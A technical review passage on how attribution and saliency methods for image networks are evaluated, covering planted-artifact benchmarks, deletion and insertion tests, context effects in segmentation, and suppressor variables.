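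In one test, researchers planted artifacts in photographs of birds. They reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, by adding a watermark, adding a stripe of noise or shifted colour, dimming the centre, or blurring the border. A network can do better than chance on such data only if it uses the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. An explanation of any of these 70 should assign nearly all the credit to the area that the alteration could affect.

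None of the five methods consistently placed its credit in the right area. The best, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients, placed 69% of its credit there, but the area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. The methods also found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. A network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class, in which case a correct heatmap of an unmarked image should highlight an area that looks empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the whole area where a watermark might have appeared as the right area, in images of both classes.

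The random relabelling is essential. In an earlier study, Adebayo and colleagues paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched their class, and concluded that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. All three strategies were consistent with the labels, so it was impossible to tell from the labels which one a network used.

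In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed a dataset in which objects at the centre and at the edge of the image both determined the label. A trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while using only the objects at the edge. They connect this to the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of many equally accurate models that rely on different information. Even when a network clearly uses a square, we cannot tell from its accuracy whether it uses the whole square, the sides or only the corners.

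Random relabelling guarantees that an accurate network uses the altered area, but not that it uses only that area. For example, a dimmed centre may be easier to recognize by comparing it with the brightness of the rest of the photograph. The rest of the photograph would then predict nothing by itself but would help the network interpret the centre. A faithful heatmap could therefore mark it as important, which the scoring rule would count as a mistake. A benchmark with tetromino shapes examines this use of background pixels directly. The objection applies less to the watermark, since a network can read it without using any information about the bird.

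Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights themselves, so they know exactly which pixels matter. Their main network has 17 layers, counts the pixels of several known colours and picks the most common one. Integrated gradients passed their test when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel. It failed when the baseline was black, with the value 0, although a person would struggle to tell the two colours apart. However, each logit in this network is a count, so no pixel changes what another contributes to it. The test checks the location and sign of each contribution.

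### One image, two tasks

Task design can also mislead researchers when they test methods without ground truth. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed comparing a trained network's heatmap for an image with the heatmap produced after replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the two maps look alike, the method is insensitive to the model. The plain gradient passed this test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it passes back through each rectifier, failed.

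Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An image of a handwritten digit on an empty background has only one thing to highlight. The maps for a random network and a trained one might both highlight the digit, and for the trained network that may well be correct. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images are used in the comparison.

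Three tasks were designed so that the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In the first, a network learned to tell whole digits from digits whose bottom half had been deleted. In the second, a rectangle, a circle or nothing was added to each digit, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. Given the same image, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. The third task put two small photographs side by side, with only one of them determining the label. In the examples shown, both methods highlighted the relevant photograph.

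These results are a good reason not to reject guided backpropagation based on the 2018 check. They are weaker evidence that its maps are accurate, because Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye. Their digit experiment also doesn't test the effect of context, since it changes the model while keeping the image fixed. A test of context would keep the model and one region of the image fixed and change the rest of the image.

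### Why deletion tests mislead

Most evaluations on photographs avoid the need for ground truth by removing or adding pixels and measuring how the model's output changes. A *deletion* test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and a heatmap is considered better if the probability of the predicted class falls faster. An *insertion* test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes both tests as widely used and trains an attribution method to optimize them directly.

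The output may also fall because an image with holes in it is unlike the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that we cannot tell from the output alone whether this or the loss of important pixels caused the drop.

AttributionLab's designers could measure the confusion because they could add or remove the network's reaction to unfamiliar pixels. In one version, the colour-counting network ignored colours outside its list, while in the other, those colours triggered arbitrary signals. Zhang and colleagues then ranked the attribution methods by their insertion scores and by their true accuracy. The two rankings correlated only moderately in the first version (0.42) and almost not at all in the second (0.02). For deletion, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

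The values that replace the pixels also matter, even for a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$. Setting the pixel to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking follows $w_i x_i$, which is the score from occlusion or integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best ranking follows $w_i$, the plain gradient. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and shows that the same instability affects real networks. In its tests of more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, the deletion ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement values.

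Insertion rankings were steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the network normally receives. The test therefore mainly measures how quickly a heatmap makes a blank image look less strange. Picard and colleagues found no existing replacement value that both removes information and keeps the image natural. With most existing values, the network still made a confident prediction on an image consisting entirely of that replacement, so these values are a poor stand-in for absent context.

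Networks also differ in how much missing pixels affect their predictions. In one experiment on small photographs, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that a ResNet-50 changed its prediction sooner than a vision transformer as random parts of the image were removed. A steeper deletion curve for the ResNet would therefore not show that its heatmap was better.

One remedy is to retrain the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* replaces the highest-scoring pixels throughout the dataset with an average colour, then trains a new network, for which such images are normal. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the test then evaluates new parameters instead of the original ones. Zhou and colleagues explain that if the original network relied on one feature and the new network reaches the same accuracy with another, the test rejects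 a correct explanation. Retraining measures what information is left in the data rather than what the original network used.

Interactions cause a further problem that no choice of filler can solve. With OR, where either input alone is enough, the test counts whichever input is removed first as useless, and occlusion counts both as useless. When the output is the product of region and surround, removing either one makes it zero. Every ranking of the two then gets the same perfect deletion score, so a heatmap that correctly shows how they combine scores no better than one that doesn't. The same limit applies to insertion, where a high score shows only that the visible pixels were sufficient along one particular sequence of masked images, according to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025).

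In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) checked several such metrics against a known answer. (A CAM is a class activation map, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM.) They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background could not predict the label. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap, measured how closely the maps from ten attribution methods matched it, and tested which metrics agreed with that measurement.

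The widely used Average Drop, which keeps the highlighted pixels and records the loss of confidence, agreed least. In a separate test on photographs, it could not distinguish real heatmaps from a trivial map that was 0.5 at all but two pixels. ARCC, a new metric that combines a deletion-type test with two others, agreed best on the shapes. One of the other two tests penalizes maps that highlight too much. The second, coherency, masks the image with its own heatmap, computes the heatmap again and rewards similarity between the two heatmaps.

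That reward makes sense on a dataset where context is irrelevant by design. But if the surround changes a region's contribution, the heatmap should change when the surround is removed, and a faithful method would lose points for showing this. A metric that performs best on isolated shapes could therefore be a poor choice for measuring context effects. The ground truth also assumes that the networks used the whole shapes. High accuracy and uninformative backgrounds make it reasonable to think that they used the shapes, but they could have used only part of each one, such as the corners of a filled triangle.

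### Rules in which one object changes the role of another

The disconnected grids, planted artifacts, colour counts and geometric shapes all test whether explanations assign credit to the right image regions. Their ground truth never includes a region that changes another region's contribution. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents SMERF, a benchmark that includes such cases.

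Its images are 64 × 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. Each image may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which gives 12 possible combinations. There are seven rules for labelling them. In the two simple rules, the label depends only on the large box or only on the letter. A third is an AND rule that requires both boxes. The remaining four are conditional. In one, if the large box is present, the label depends on whether the small box is there, and if the large box is absent, the label depends on the letter. The other three swap the boxes, reverse the condition or do both.

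For each rule, Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional network and tested it on new images of every combination that has a label under that rule. Accuracy was at least 90% for each combination and usually 100%. Checking each combination is much better than checking overall accuracy because the combinations include pairs of images that differ in a single object, and a network that ignored a relevant object would fail on some of them. But irrelevant objects could still shift the logits slightly, as in the experiment of Schwenke and Atzmueller.

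By their count, Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods, or 15 with variants. These included the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP. They also tested DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. The main score was the share of all credit that fell on the relevant objects, and a method succeeded if that share exceeded 0.5.

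With the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average. The exceptions included the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which had both passed the checks of Yona and Greenfeld and of Rao and colleagues. Even with the simple rules, adding irrelevant objects to the image reduced the credit given to the relevant one. With the AND and the conditional rules, the relevant share fell for every method. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT stayed close to the 0.5 mark on average, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. Only a version of LRP succeeded on every combination for the AND, and no method did so for the other four complex rules.

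The networks for the complex rules were larger and were trained on more images, so the rules were not the only difference. But the drop also appeared when Kim and colleagues used two standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG16, for both kinds of rule. The worst scores were even lower when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums instead of black.

The largest failures came from the conditional rules. In one of these rules, the large box determines which feature matters. Most methods succeeded when the large box was absent and the small box present, so that the letter determined the label. All methods failed when the large box was present, with or without the small one. For 13 of the 15 variants, the worst combination was the large box with the letter B. The large box makes the letter irrelevant, but most methods attributed more importance to the letter than to the box.

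Part of this failure may come from the scoring. Let $b$ and $d$ be 1 when the large and small boxes are present, and let $t$ be 1 for the letter B and 0 for A. If the network computed the rule exactly, its output could be

$$f = b\,d + (1-b)\,t$$

For an image with the large box and the letter B, $f = 0$. With the letter A and no boxes as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give −½ to the large box and ½ to the letter. If we ignore the signs, each object gets half of the credit, so an exact calculation just misses the 0.5 threshold. The letter gets half because it would affect $f$ if the box were absent. Occlusion gives −1 to the box and 0 to the letter, which agrees with the benchmark.

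With all three objects present, the Shapley values are ½ for the letter, ½ for the small box and 0 for the large box, even though the large box makes the letter irrelevant. The large box gets 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel in the average. Kim and colleagues count the letter as an error here too. Their ground truth lists the objects that the rule uses for a given image, while a Shapley value also includes what would happen if some of those objects were missing. Both are sensible definitions of relevance, and a method can meet one without meeting the other. The Shapley values do not justify giving the letter more than half, as some methods did, and they do not explain the failures on simple rules.

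Kim and colleagues also compared integrated gradients maps of the same images under different rules. Every map highlighted almost every object, and the large box often looked most important even under rules where it was irrelevant. A person who saw only one of these maps could not work out which rule the network had learned. As with models A and B, a pair of maps would reveal more. Under the formula above, the letter B has a Shapley value of 1 when it is alone and ½ when the large box is added, although the letter has not changed. SMERF contains the images for this comparison, but its scores measure how credit is divided within each image, not how an object's credit changes between images.

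## Digits on background textures linked to their class

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel with a class, so if an object's pixels stay the same but their labels change, the cause must be the surroundings. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used this to look for context effects in photographs. They deleted one object at a time, filled the hole with background generated by a second network, and compared the labels on the rest of the image. In one street scene, deleting a car made the segmentation network mark a sidewalk where there was none.

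This test can only check objects that someone has already outlined, but an explanation method should find the relevant context by itself. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for this in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* and tested it on images to which they had added the relevant context themselves.

### The images and the planted link

Each image is greyscale, measures 64 × 64 pixels, and contains one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. One texture fills the digit, and two others fill the upper and lower halves of the background. The network must label each pixel as either background or the digit's class.

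In the unbiased version of the dataset, every texture is equally likely to appear with every digit. In the strongly biased version, one texture appears in a randomly chosen half of the image if and only if a particular digit is present. In the weakly biased version, this texture always accompanies its digit but also appears behind the other digits. Hoyer and colleagues paired each of the ten digits with each of five textures, and made a weakly biased and a strongly biased training set of 50,000 images for each of the 50 pairings.

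A digit's shape also identifies its class, so a network could label these images correctly without using the texture. To find out whether the trained networks relied on the texture, Hoyer and colleagues tested them on unbiased images. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. Accuracy fell for the linked digit, and fell further after training with the strong link. It also fell for digits of similar shape. For example, networks trained with a texture linked to nine did worse on fours, probably because some fours now appeared on the nine's texture.

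The networks had therefore learned to use the texture, but the drop does not show an interaction. The texture could only be adding a constant to the logit for its digit, as a street scene did to the log-odds of a car in the 2010 detector, and so tipping ambiguous shapes towards that class. Outside the digit, the logit for background could still be the highest.

### Restoring just enough context

Grid saliency starts from the object alone and searches for context to put back:

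1. Take the region $R$ that the network labelled as the digit, and record the probability of that class at each of its pixels.
2. Paint everything outside $R$ a uniform grey.
3. Lay a coarse mask of 4 × 4 cells over the image. A cell with the value 0 leaves the background grey, and a cell with the value 1 restores it fully.
4. Starting with every cell at 0.5, adjust the mask by gradient descent for 100 steps to restore the original probabilities inside $R$ with as little context as possible.

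The last step minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u\in R}\max\big(f_u(x)-f_u(x_M),\,0\big), \qquad x_M = M\circ x + (1-M)\circ x_R$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_R$ is the digit on grey, $M$ is the mask enlarged to the size of the image, $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $f_u$ is the probability of the chosen class at pixel $u$. The first term grows with the amount of context restored, and $\lambda$ (0.05 in this experiment) sets its weight. The second term is the average shortfall in probability inside the digit. If the digit on grey already scores as high as in the full image, the best mask is empty, which means the digit needs no context.

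The shade of grey chosen as the baseline affects the result. Hoyer and colleagues tried five shades, from black to white, and for each image kept the one that gave the lowest shortfall with no context restored. This prevents a digit from disappearing into a grey of the same brightness, but it also makes context look as unnecessary as possible. They also acknowledge that gradient descent may miss the best solution and that the final mask often includes context the network could do without.

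### How the heatmaps scored

A *detection* score measures how much of the background a map highlights, and a *localization* score measures how much of that highlighting falls in the correct half:

$$\text{detection} = \frac{\sum_{u\in C} M_u}{|C|}, \qquad \text{localization} = \frac{\sum_{u\in B} M_u}{\sum_{u\in C} M_u}$$

$C$ is the whole background, and $B$ is the half that has the linked texture. Detection should be higher for the linked digit than for the others. Localization should be close to 1, while a map unaffected by the texture scores about 0.5.

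For comparison, Hoyer and colleagues computed the gradient of the digit's average score with respect to the background pixels. They also adapted integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image (25 here). They presented the detection scores as colours rather than numbers.

| | Detection | Localization |
|---|---|---|
| Grid saliency | Higher for the linked digit, with both strong and weak links | Above 0.9 |
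| Gradient | Unreliable, varies with the texture | About 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Unreliable, varies with the texture | About 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | High for the linked digit, but also for others | About 0.5 |

Grid saliency did about equally well with three different networks. The ground truth for localization is also reliable, because the design of the images determines which half contains the linked texture, and the test on unbiased images showed that the networks use that texture.

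The comparison with the other methods is less convincing. The paper's version of integrated gradients leaves out the multiplication by $\Delta$, the difference between the image and the baseline, and takes absolute values. The scores therefore no longer add up to the change in output, and they cannot show whether a texture raises or lowers the probability of the digit. More importantly, all three of the other methods use gradients, while grid saliency changes the context and measures the result. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, questioned the comparison for this reason. Occluding each half of the background in turn would have been an obvious method to compare. It needs only two extra runs of the network and might well have found the correct half too. Without this comparison, we cannot tell how much of grid saliency's lead comes from searching for a small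 mask and how much from altering the context at all.

### A cow on a road and people near bicycles

Hoyer and colleagues also applied grid saliency to photographs, including one of a cow that a network had labelled as a horse. The map for "horse" highlighted the road, and when they removed all the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. They concluded that the network had learned from its training data that horses are more likely than cows to appear on roads.

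The label change is good evidence that the surroundings caused the mistake, because the cow's pixels stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the map, since the search begins with the cow on a plain background. The search could highlight something only because the probability of "horse" had already dropped in that image, so both the map and the removal test were bound to show that context mattered. A better check of the map would remove only the road from the scene. The training-data explanation is plausible, but Hoyer and colleagues did not report how often horses and cows appear on roads in that data.

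They then counted how often the highlighted context fell on each kind of object in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table gives the shares for people on bicycles or motorcycles ("riders") and people on foot ("persons").

| True class | Network's label | Share on bicycles | Share on buildings | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% | 160 |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% | 67 |
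| Person | Person | 3% | 22% | 217 |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% | 45 |

The maps highlight bicycles more when the network's label is "rider", whether or not that label is correct. We would expect this if bicycles help the network label a person as a rider. But when a car hides a rider's bicycle, there is less bicycle to highlight, and the rider may also be harder to label correctly. In a separate analysis, Hoyer and colleagues compared the maps with the objects found in a band around each segment, and the maps for riders still favoured bicycles. They reported no such comparison for the mistakes. The counts also leave out images where the search returned an empty mask or failed to restore about 90% of the original score, so they don't measure how often context matters.

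Another example shows a pedestrian pushing a stroller. The network labelled the head, shoulders and arms as a rider and the rest of the body as a person. The map for the rider part highlighted the arms and the stroller's handles, which Hoyer and colleagues compare to the handles of a bicycle. This resemblance could plausibly explain the rider label, but nobody tested that by removing the stroller.

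### Sufficient context and changed contributions

Grid saliency shows which context is enough to restore a prediction, but not whether that context changes what the object contributes. Models A and B from the hand-solved examples illustrate this. Let the object be $c=2$, the surround $s=2$ and the blank surround 0, and let $m$, between 0 and 1, control how much of the surround to restore. Model A then outputs $2+2m$, and model B outputs $4m$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the search restores the whole surround in both cases, so the two maps are identical even though the surround changes the object's contribution in B and not in A.

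The shortfall at the start of the search, 2 in A and 4 in B, is the whole context effect. To find out how much of it is interaction, we would also need the surround's effect with the object blanked out, which is 2 in A and 0 in B. In the digit experiment, we would measure this by replacing the digit with grey and checking how much the linked texture raises the logit for its class at the same pixels. Grid saliency always keeps the object, so it never measures this.

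The method also misses context that works against a prediction. Painting the background grey removes any harmful texture, and restoring it would not help the prediction. Hoyer and colleagues point out that their maps therefore do not show why networks trained with a texture linked to nine do worse on fours. This is a serious limitation for studying how context affects recognition, because context can make an object harder to recognize as well as easier.

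### Later work on segmentation and depth

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, address the missing negative effects. They argue that removing all the context at once makes a network behave abnormally, so they replace one small patch of the surroundings at a time with patches from other images in the same dataset and measure how the segmentation of a fixed region changes. In photographs of skin lesions, 14.5% of the patches improved the segmentation by a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, and 14.8% made it worse. The rest had no noticeable effect. However, most of the effects were small, and random variation around zero would also split them about evenly. Replacing patches one at a time also makes two patches look irrelevant if either is enough on its own, as in an OR.

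In *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) also let the search remove parts of the object. Their method starts from the segmented object, expands the visible area until the network reproduces its original segmentation closely enough, and then removes whatever it can. In everyday photographs, the remaining area was on average about a fifth of the object's size and often concentrated along its outline. In abdominal scans, it was more than eleven times the size of the organ. Hasany and colleagues suggest that organs need more context because they resemble the tissue around them. The method still only finds a region that is sufficient for the segmentation, and that region combines object and context.

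In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) say that heatmaps for segmentation often just resemble the predicted mask. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to make a separate map for each channel of a network layer, and calculated how much of the channel's positive relevance fell outside the object. They then altered the backgrounds and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The two measures correlated at 0.55 to 0.80 across four networks. Both depend on relevance propagation, so the comparison partly tests the method against itself.

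Their frisbee experiment is more direct. The maps showed that an object detector relied on channels that respond to dogs to detect the frisbee. When the researchers erased the dog from a photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee's logit by about 6% in images with a dog, but had no significant effect in images without one. This confirms that the detector used the dog as context, though the results would be the same if the dog simply added to the frisbee's logit.

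Other dense predictions allow similar tests. In *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*, Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues blacked out parts of 110 underwater photographs and measured the effect on two versions of Depth Anything, a transformer that estimates the distance to every pixel from a single image. Many of the pixels that most influenced a region's estimated depth lay outside the region. Relative to the area covered, though, hiding a region had the largest effect on its own estimated depth. Hiding the water also affected the estimates for fish and divers more than hiding them affected the estimate for the water. A single heatmap for the whole image would have merged these effects.

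Researchers disagree on whether a segmentation map should highlight context. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) note that people almost always judge these maps by how convincing they look, and propose a benchmark instead. One of its tests covers the highest-scoring pixels inside the target and rewards a large drop in the target's score. An occlusion method does best, as expected, since it builds its maps by covering regions and measuring the same drop. Another test covers the highest-scoring pixels outside the target and penalizes any change in the target's score as "leakage". On this test, a map that correctly identified the dog as important for the frisbee would do worse than one that highlighted irrelevant grass.

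## Background pixels used to correct a reading elsewhere

A grey patch in a photograph may be a pale surface in shadow or a dark one in bright light. A network that estimates the surface's shade therefore needs to account for the lighting, which it can infer from the background. If the lighting is unrelated to the shade, the background is a *suppressor variable*, an input that has no statistical link to the answer by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling a disturbance in another input (here, the effect of lighting on the patch).

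Suppressors also occur outside images. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can use a patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give credit to the background or the patient's age. Haufe and colleagues argue that such credit misleads people, while others consider it correct because the model does use these inputs. Much of the experimental evidence comes from Haufe and collaborators, who usually score explanations by their own definition of importance.

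### The same reading in two kinds of light

The simplest example has two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $z$ is the shade of the surface, $d$ is the disturbance from the lighting, $x_1$ is the reading from the patch, and $x_2$ is the reading from the background. Brightness is closer to shade multiplied by light, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly.

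Suppose the patch reads 4. The shade is only 1 if the background reads 3, because the light is strong, but it is 4 if the background reads 0. The table gives the scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ in both cases.

| | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Input times gradient | (4, −3) | (4, 0) |
| Same, with a baseline of 1.5 for both inputs | (2.5, −1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |

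Input times gradient multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. For a linear model with a zero baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the same values as input times gradient, so the result holds for all four methods.

The patch scores 4 in both images, although it indicates a different shade in each. Because the model is additive, these equal scores are faithful to it, and comparing the two maps shows, correctly, that there is no interaction. The whole context effect appears in the background's score, which is −3 in one image and 0 in the other. The plain gradient does not show this effect.

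Even the background's score is easy to misread. Many heatmaps use absolute values, which turn −3 into 3 and make the background look like further evidence for the same answer. When $x_2 = 0$, the background scores zero, but the model relies on that reading just as much, because it is the reason the 4 needs no correction. A baseline of 1.5, roughly "average light", is more informative because the background then scores −1.5 in strong light and 1.5 in weak light.

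Changing the form of the output can introduce an interaction, as with log-odds and probabilities. Suppose a model outputs the shade, calculated as brightness divided by illumination, instead of its logarithm. A patch with a brightness of 40 then contributes 0.8 when the illumination is 50 and 0.2 when it is 200. The patch's contribution now depends on the background, even though the model corrects for illumination in the same way.

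### Why many methods credit the background

In real data, the background seldom records the disturbance perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a version with two classes in which the noise in $x_1$ and the noise in $x_2$ are only partly correlated. The best possible classifier is still linear, with weights in the ratio

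$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the two noise terms. Unless $c$ is zero, the classifier has to use the suppressor. Its weight can even be the larger of the two. If the background records the disturbance at a third of its strength, for example, the model must multiply $x_2$ by 3 before subtracting it. Someone who reads weights as importance would conclude that the background matters three times as much as the patch.

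Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in this setting. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, the usual form of SHAP and pixel flipping (a form of deletion test) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Removing $x_2$ leaves the disturbance in $x_1$ uncorrected and increases the model's errors, so a deletion test favors any heatmap that marks the background as important.

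A few methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output over the training data. In the example above, the output is $z$, which is unrelated to $d$, so $x_2$ scores zero. Methods of this kind need the training data because the weights alone are not enough to identify a suppressor. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the same weights could belong to a model that combines two independent pieces of evidence about the answer.

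Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested these ideas on images of 8 × 8 pixels in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The class determined the strength of two blobs, one in the top left corner and one in the bottom left. A distractor unrelated to the class added blobs in the top left and top right corners. A classifier could therefore use the top right corner to remove the distractor's effect from the top left. The experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 images each, with correlated noise across all the pixels.

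The linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong enough. LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods assigned substantial importance to the top right corner. Some assigned it much more than the bottom left, which contained signal without the distractor. The main score was the probability that a pixel related to the class ranks above an unrelated one, so a random ranking would score 0.5. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, while Pattern and related methods approached 1.

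These scores do not measure faithfulness. The gradient of a linear model is the model's weights, so it cannot be wrong about which pixels the model uses. The methods that did best also have a drawback for studying context. Wilming and colleagues noticed that PatternNet, an extension of Pattern to neural networks, produced maps for single images that closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. A map that hardly changes from one image to the next can't show the effect of changing the background.

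### Tetrominoes on smooth and rough noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear tasks. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks, each with two classes:

- In the linear task, a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
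- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but scale the background instead.
- In the third task, a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a greyscale photograph. In white noise, every pixel is independent, so the pixels around a shape contain no information about the noise on the shape. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar. A network can then estimate the noise on the shape from the pixels next to it and subtract that estimate, which makes those neighbouring pixels suppressors.

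The accuracy figures suggest that the models used background pixels in roughly this way. On white noise, the linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the mixture. On smoothed noise, it reached 100% with a weight of only 0.02. This evidence is indirect, but it is hard to see how a fainter shape could be easier to classify unless the classifier was cancelling the background.

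Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and treated the pixels of the tetrominoes as the correct explanation. They measured the share of credit on those pixels and the *earth mover's distance*, which is how far the credit would have to move to match the correct map. Scores were usually worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. The share of credit dropped most clearly for shapes in random positions. No method was best in every case, and the methods often produced very different maps for networks with similar accuracy.

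Clark and colleagues also scored maps that ignore the model, including one from a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. On smoothed noise, the filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in both the XOR task and the task with random positions. They advise some caution about the random-position task because its shapes had to be unusually prominent for the networks to learn them.

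The filter scores well because subtracting a pixel's neighbours is a good way to remove a smooth background, and a network that uses suppressors makes much the same correction. The filter displays only the corrected result, while an attribution map also displays the pixels used to make the correction. Since the filter contains no information about the network, its high score means that the benchmark rewards finding the shape, even when the output doesn't explain the network.

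Another weakness of the comparison between the two kinds of noise is that the shapes in most tasks were fainter on smoothed noise, because their strength was set separately for each background. Fainter shapes may be harder to explain for other reasons. A later study that kept the strength fixed is more convincing on this point.

### Credit for a watermark that a network never saw

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used photographs of cats and dogs to test whether a heatmap that highlights the background shows that the network learned to use it. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor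 where it overlapped the animal. The third had no watermarks.

Only the first group of networks treated the watermark as a sign of a dog. They ranked a random dog image above a random cat image 92% of the time on data like their training data, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained on the balanced version stayed at about 89% on every test set.

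The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to every test image with and without the watermark, and measured how much credit each method gave the watermark's area. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this credit, while whether it had been linked to the class in training explained at most 3%. All five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

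A network trained without watermarks cannot have learned to subtract them, so the importance its maps assign to a watermark does not prove suppression. That importance may still be partly faithful, because watermarks did affect the output of these networks. Their performance on the balanced test images fell from 90% to 87% when watermarks appeared. People could not tell from the maps whether the watermark acted as a shortcut, a correction or a plain disturbance.

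### Attempts to remove the credit

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal, which applies the idea behind Pattern to individual predictions:

1. Fit a simple linear model around the image, as LIME does, to get a weight for each region.
2. Take real images from the training data, giving more weight to those that resemble the image.
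3. Calculate the linear model's output $\tilde y$ for each of them.
4. Score each region by how closely it varies with that output.

With one common penalty for large scores, the result for region $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example of the patch and its lighting, $\tilde y$ equals $z$. If step 2 treats all images alike and $\lambda$ is zero, the scores are (1, 0).

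Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of exactly zero for the suppressor in a similar nonlinear example. Their derivation assumes that giving similar images more weight leaves the covariances unchanged, which is true only if the weighting is very wide. In the patch example, with normally distributed data and a bell-shaped weighting three times as wide as the spread of $d$, the background's score is −0.1 times the patch's score. If the weighting is only as wide as the spread of $d$, it is −0.5 times the patch's score. The method therefore reduces the background's credit but may not remove it.

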